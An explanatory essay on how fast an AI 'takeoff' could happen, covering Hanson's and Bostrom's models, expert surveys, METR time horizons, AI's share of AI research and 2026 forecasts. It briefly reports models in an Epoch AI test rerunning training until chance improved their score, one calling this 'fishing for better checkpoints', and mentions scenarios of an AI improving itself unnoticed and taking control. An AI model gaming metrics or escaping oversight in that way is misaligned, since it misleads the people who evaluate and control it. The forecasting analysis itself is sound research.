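Hanson also expected very rapid change. His *Economics Of The Singularity*, in the same June 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum as Vinge's essay, describes history as a few long periods of steady growth with sudden changes between them. Foraging populations doubled about every 250,000 years and farming populations about every 900 years. After the Industrial Revolution, world output came to double about every 15 years. Each change made growth 60 to 250 times as fast and took much less time than a single doubling had taken before it.

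Hanson wrote that if another change followed the pattern, the economy would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". His rounded figures give a somewhat longer range, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). The shorter range fits another version of his model, which Bostrom cited, with an underlying industrial doubling time of 6.3 years and a next doubling time of about two weeks.

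Two past changes are not much to extrapolate from, and the population figures for foragers are rough. Hanson admitted it would be foolish to expect all the patterns to continue, but thought it just as foolish to ignore them. Bostrom relied little on the pattern in his own argument.

Hanson's proposed cause was machines that could replace human workers. He thought the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century was to scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer. The copies wouldn't need to be smarter than people. About two-thirds of income in rich countries went directly to wages, so machines that could do people's jobs would affect almost everything, while even radical nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing cheaper. Factories could also make machine workers much faster than families can raise human ones, and the cost of each machine would fall along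 with the cost of computing.

On this model, if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would begin to double every year within about three years of the first clear departure from its normal ups and downs. It might then grow a millionfold within another two years, so the transformation would take about five years from the first signs. Even at the new pace, an economy that doubled every month would grow by only a tenth in 100 hours, and one that doubled every week by half. People could fail to keep up with such growth, but it would be hard to miss. Hanson also mentioned scenarios in which a single machine improves itself unnoticed for a week and then takes over the world, and called them "interesting but unlikely to come to pass anytime soon".

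### Bostrom's classes and equation

Much of this argument had suffered from loose definitions, which Bostrom tightened in *Superintelligence*. He measured takeoff from the point where a machine roughly matches an individual adult to the point where it vastly exceeds the combined abilities of present-day humanity. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Vinge's 100 hours would count as fast, and a three-year takeoff would be moderate, although it is soft in Vinge's sense.

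Bostrom chose his three classes of takeoff according to what people would have time to do. In a slow takeoff, governments could negotiate treaties and universities could train new experts. In a moderate one, people could use existing institutions but would have little time to build new ones. In a fast one, almost everything would depend on earlier preparations, and people might notice nothing unusual until it was too late.

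He conceded that nothing like a fast or moderate takeoff had ever happened. He still thought a slow one improbable, and he organised his reasons around a simple relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement, so when it is high, a lot of effort produces little progress. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on the book, points out that the relation is true by definition. The speed of takeoff therefore depends on how optimisation power and recalcitrance change during it.

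Bostrom expected more effort to go into improving a machine as it neared the human level, because it would attract money and researchers. Later it might pass a "crossover", after which it would do most of the work of improving itself. He thought resistance to improvement might fall at the same time. If a single missing insight had held back human-level AI, the finished machine could jump from well below human ability to well above it. It might also gain quickly by reading everything on the Internet or by moving to more hardware.

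The reading-group post gives an example of how far away crossover can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster. If its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the company saves about 0.05 percent of its work time. Its next improvement will come slightly sooner, but this effect is far too small to be an explosion. Greater effort may also produce less progress than one would expect. The post compares funding for renewable energy, which jumped after the 1979 oil crisis, with several measures of technical progress and finds surprisingly little relationship. That is only one field, but it counts against the idea that a large increase in funding would by itself speed up AI.

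A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* raises a sharper objection to falling resistance, asking why a machine that can read extremely fast would reach human level without already having read most of the Internet. Researchers would presumably use easy sources of improvement, such as extra text and hardware, as soon as they could, leaving little for a sudden jump. A defender of Bostrom can reply that weaker machines may be unable to use those resources at all, but would have to explain why ability has such a sharp threshold.

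### Hours or years from the same equation

Two simple cases show how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Let I stand for intelligence, with 1 as the human level, and suppose that the machine does all the work of improving itself, so that effort is proportional to I. If resistance stays constant, then

dI/dt = kI

and the solution is I = I₀e^(kt), where I₀ is the starting level and k is a constant. This is ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69/k. If a doubling takes a year, intelligence grows a thousandfold in ten years. If it takes an hour, the same growth takes ten hours.

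Now suppose that resistance falls as the machine improves, halving every time I doubles. Then

dI/dt = kI²

and the solution is I = I₀/(1 − kI₀t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(kI₀). Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so this is the series T / (1 − r) again, with r equal to one half. Starting at the human level, the two-year version of that series corresponds to k at 0.5 per year, and the twenty-hour version to k at 0.05 per hour.

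The squared equation outpaces steady growth that starts at the same rate. But with k at 0.5 per year, it takes almost two years to reach a thousandfold increase, while steady growth that doubles every hour gets there in ten hours. The form of the equation determines whether growth accelerates, and k determines whether it takes hours or years. Good's argument is a reason to expect some kind of feedback, but neither it nor Bostrom's relation gives a value for k.

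Resistance could also rise. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) worked out that if it rises in step with intelligence, the machine's greater ability and the greater difficulty of its task roughly cancel. Intelligence then grows by a fixed amount each year, with no explosion. This resembles Hanson's 1998 objection that easy improvements come first. Bostrom had discussed diminishing returns as a reason resistance might rise, though Benthall wrote that Bostrom hadn't mentioned the possibility. But Bostrom thought resistance was likely to be low around the human level.

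Benthall also argued that a machine can't improve its predictions very far by changing only itself. Its calculations can at best be perfectly accurate, it can't run faster than its hardware allows, and it has to deal with the outside world to get better data. The point about data is serious for the same reason as More's point about experiments. The limits on accuracy and speed matter less than they seem to, because if the first human-level AI is far below them, it could still improve enormously before reaching them.

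### What AI experts expected

Bostrom also had some survey evidence. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on human-level AI, members of a Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited AI authors. Of the 549 people invited, 170 answered.

The survey defined human-level AI as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents assumed that such a machine would exist at some point, and estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years of that point. The median estimates were 10 percent for two years and 75 percent for 30. Among the highly cited authors, they were 5 percent and 50 percent.

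Respondents were not asked about a takeoff in hours, but such a takeoff would also fall within two years, so at least half of them should have given it a chance of 10 percent or less. The survey's endpoint for a takeoff was also lower than Bostrom's own, since a machine can outperform every individual person without outperforming humanity as a whole.

The sample was also skewed toward the first two groups, which had attended conferences organised by Müller and Bostrom and replied at much higher rates than the others. People from the conferences on human-level AI supplied 72 of the 170 responses and gave the highest medians, 15 percent and 90 percent. The summary that experts expected superintelligence in less than 30 years fits their answers well, but the highly cited authors gave it at most a 50 percent chance. The survey shows little support at the time for a sudden takeoff, even in a sample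 that probably leaned toward one. Bostrom reported the results in his book but disagreed with them, putting a higher probability on superintelligence arriving relatively soon after human-level AI.

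## What AI progress shows about a sudden takeoff, 2018 to 2026

Bostrom and the experts he surveyed were guessing about machines that didn't exist yet. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to check takeoff speed against economic statistics. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is still valuable enough to transform the economy. The extremely capable AI would therefore arrive in a world that was already changing very fast.

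According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years, so even a slow takeoff would be an enormous economic boom. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

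In a late 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that progress can look smooth on the right graph and still change the world abruptly. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Hardly anyone notices the year it goes from 5 to 15, but the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society. Yudkowsky also thought regulation and slow adoption could keep weaker AI from adding much to economic output before the strongest AI arrived.

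That reply weakens the test more than it weakens Christiano's argument. A laboratory could go from human-level to far superhuman AI in a month without visibly affecting that year's output. The test also gets harder to pass if powerful AI comes early. Suppose output first doubles within a single year in 2029. To pass the test, it would also have to double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. If it grew by 3 percent in each of the first two years, it would need to grow by about 37 percent in each of the next two.

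### How fast time horizons are growing

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures ability more directly. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes in half of its attempts. A model with a 27-hour horizon may finish a 27-hour task much sooner than a person would.

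The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. That is very fast compared with most technologies, but only about 0.6 percent a day. In 100 hours, Vinge's 2005 limit for a hard takeoff, the horizon would grow by less than 3 percent. A tenfold rise in one day would require a doubling every 7.2 hours, about 360 times faster than the measured rate.

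The doubling time has also been shrinking. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. It is now about 110 days. If roughly four doublings separate the last two figures, each took about 5 percent less time than the one before. If that continued, all the remaining doublings would take T / (1 − r), or about six years with T at 110 days and r at 0.95. This is much too rough to be a forecast, because METR changed its tasks between those two figures, and r at 0.9 would halve the answer. But at 5 percent per step, the doubling time wouldn't fall to 7.2 hours for another 115 doublings, so a takeoff in hours would require a break from the trend.

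The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Long tasks add more uncertainty because there are few of them and METR often has to estimate how long people would take. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated one model's horizon at about 12 hours early in 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

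A time horizon also doesn't measure intelligence. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AIs' judgment also lags behind their coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

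In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argues that forecasters read far too much into METR's chart. He compared estimates based on the chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those in the companies' data. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. The gap is plausible because real work involves unclear goals and other people, and it is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can replace an employee for 27 hours.

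All of these measurements come from a period when people were still directing AI research. Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to a chain reaction, where a system's growth just below the threshold is a poor guide to its growth just above it. A smooth trend makes a sudden jump less likely, but doesn't rule out one that begins when machines can improve themselves without people.

### How much of AI research AI does

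In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how close the company was to that point. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records and sorted them into categories. Claude examined how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" about 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

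The rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months resembles a takeoff partly because of the rating scale. If Claude's part in many tasks grew gradually but crossed the line between "collaborates" and "leads" in the same few months, the percentage would jump. Claude was also rating its own maker's use of Claude. The percentage doesn't show how much faster the research went, since the remaining tasks may be the slow ones.

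METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR's investigators had unusual access to Anthropic, although the report notes that the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further. Outsiders can't check much of this, but it is the best direct evidence so far that Good's feedback loop has begun to operate, with people still involved.

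Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models could do AI research without people (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models 3,000 hours each of time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, to invent a better way of refining a trained model. It compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its method slowed training, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a method that did not improve performance. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

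The test covered one problem and two models, and the human method had succeeded and been published, so most human researchers would presumably have failed the same assignment too. Newer models scored better, but they already had information about the method and still didn't fully match it. The result is compatible with METR's. An assistant that writes code and runs experiments can double a laboratory's speed while people choose the ideas and catch the errors, but an intelligence explosion in Good's sense requires the machine to do those things as well.

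### An abrupt change in mathematics

Mathematics is the field where AI has come closest to a sudden takeoff. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. About sixteen months later, on November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

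djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. No comparable jump appears in METR's time horizons, which kept doubling every few months. This is what Yudkowsky's side of the 2021 debate would expect. Many famous problems lay just beyond what people could do, and a steadily improving machine reached a lot of them at about the same time.

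On one day in October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing time. Mathematicians who hadn't been following the field could fairly say that everything changed in a day, but OpenAI had spent years building the model.

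Mathematics is also among the most favorable fields for rapid AI progress, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. If AI took more than a year to go from the level of a gifted student to superhuman in mathematics, fields that depend on physical experiments will probably take longer, unless a much stronger AI arrives first.

### What could stretch or shorten a takeoff

More's objection from 1998, that a fast mind still has to wait for experiments, now has rough numbers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled. Overall progress comes partly from larger training runs, so better algorithms must have been arriving about 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding those algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing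 power stays fixed, then

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor)

so the labor must have sped up by the square of 2 to 3, or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10, because the easiest ideas go first. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

A takeoff that fit a year of algorithmic progress at the old rate into 100 hours would have to go about 88 times as fast. By the same formula, researchers would have to work 88 squared, or roughly 7,700, times as fast as they did without AI, even before ideas got harder to find. A simple formula is unreliable that far outside the range of the data. A much smarter researcher might need far fewer experiments, and labor would then speed up progress more than the square root implies.

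Human review is another delay. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by the middle of 2026 Claude was producing code faster than Anthropic's engineers could review it, and compares this to Amdahl's law. Under that law, the part of a process that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If a cycle of AI development takes a year and 1 percent of it can't be sped up, that 1 percent alone takes about 88 hours.

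A company could remove the reviewers to save time, but it would still have to train the new model, and large training runs take weeks or months. More hardware can shorten some of this work. The 3,000 GPU-hours in Epoch AI's experiment would take 125 days on one chip and three hours on a thousand, if the work divided perfectly. An AI might also improve without a full retraining, by using better tools, running more copies of itself or refining an existing model. These are the most likely routes to a very short takeoff, though a fixed stock of chips would limit each of them.

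Forethought, a research group, studied an explosion driven by better software with no increase in hardware. In a 2025 paper, Tom Davidson concluded that training each new model from scratch would slow such an explosion but probably not prevent it, since better algorithms also shorten training. In a second paper that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden gave about a 60 percent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Governments would struggle to keep up with ten years of progress in one, but they would have months to respond rather than hours.

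### An early date is not a short transition

Forecasters writing for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply revised their dates in late 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cited METR's assessment of Anthropic, and all of them now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed its development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

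The researcher Ege Erdil argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025 that full automation was still decades away. In his view, AI research depends on computing power and experiments as well as ideas, so better software alone would run into bottlenecks.

Neither date determines how long the transition would last. Someone could expect superhuman AI to arrive gradually by 2027, or suddenly, over a single weekend, decades later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) explains that in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, going from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes most of a year. At the pace Lifland and Kokotajlo measured in early 2026, 65 percent of the scenario's, it would take from late 2027 to mid-2029. A year is nearly 90 times as long as Vinge's 100 hours, so even this group, which many people consider alarmist, has described a takeoff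 that Bostrom would call moderate.

Christiano, the leading advocate of slow takeoff, has shortened his timelines so much that he is now among those warning of the least time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November he predicted very rapid progress very soon, said AIs might take control within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. Weaker AI did come first and did change software and mathematics, so his new forecast doesn't refute his 2018 argument. But weaker AI may not have transformed the whole economy in time to meet his test.

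In its *Technical primer*, published on November 30, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) declined to predict how fast AI would progress. The primer notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

### Has it already begun?

Some people in the AI industry think the Singularity has already arrived. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "We are now, like, in the singularity". Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) disputes this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the case at more length in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that October. In the published text, *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) quotes Vinge's 1993 passage about progress on "a still-shorter time scale" and declares that "The singularity is here".

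In a lecture to economists, Clark cited evidence that AI has begun to work at the frontier of science, including mathematics, the design of viruses and the remote operation of laboratory equipment. He expects science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years". For Vinge, the Singularity required greater-than-human intelligence, whereas Clark describes it as progress too fast for people to keep up with easily. AI has arguably met Vinge's requirement in mathematics but not in general. If Clark is right that the Singularity has begun, it is so far a soft takeoff, slow enough for people involved in it to discuss it as it happens.

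In a new introduction to a 2005 review that credits Vinge with popularising the Singularity, the economist John Quiggin considers what happens as computation gets cheaper (*The singularity and the knife-edge*, 2026). If a 1 percent fall in price raises use by more than 1 percent, total spending on computation grows, and AI could take over more and more of the economy. For decades, falling prices and rising use have roughly cancelled out, and information technology's share of the economy has stayed about the same. Quiggin thinks it slightly more plausible at present that AI will transform coding and mathematics and leave many other fields largely unaffected, though he adds that nobody can be sure.

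Quiggin's argument is about markets. It applies more to the sort of change Clark describes, which has to pass through companies, laboratories and shops, than to a machine that escaped human control, which wouldn't need customers. The 2005 review gives an everyday example of how uneven that change can be. Quiggin had waited six weeks for an American publisher to post him Ray Kurzweil's book on the Singularity, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship, while anyone with an Internet connection could download many other books in minutes.
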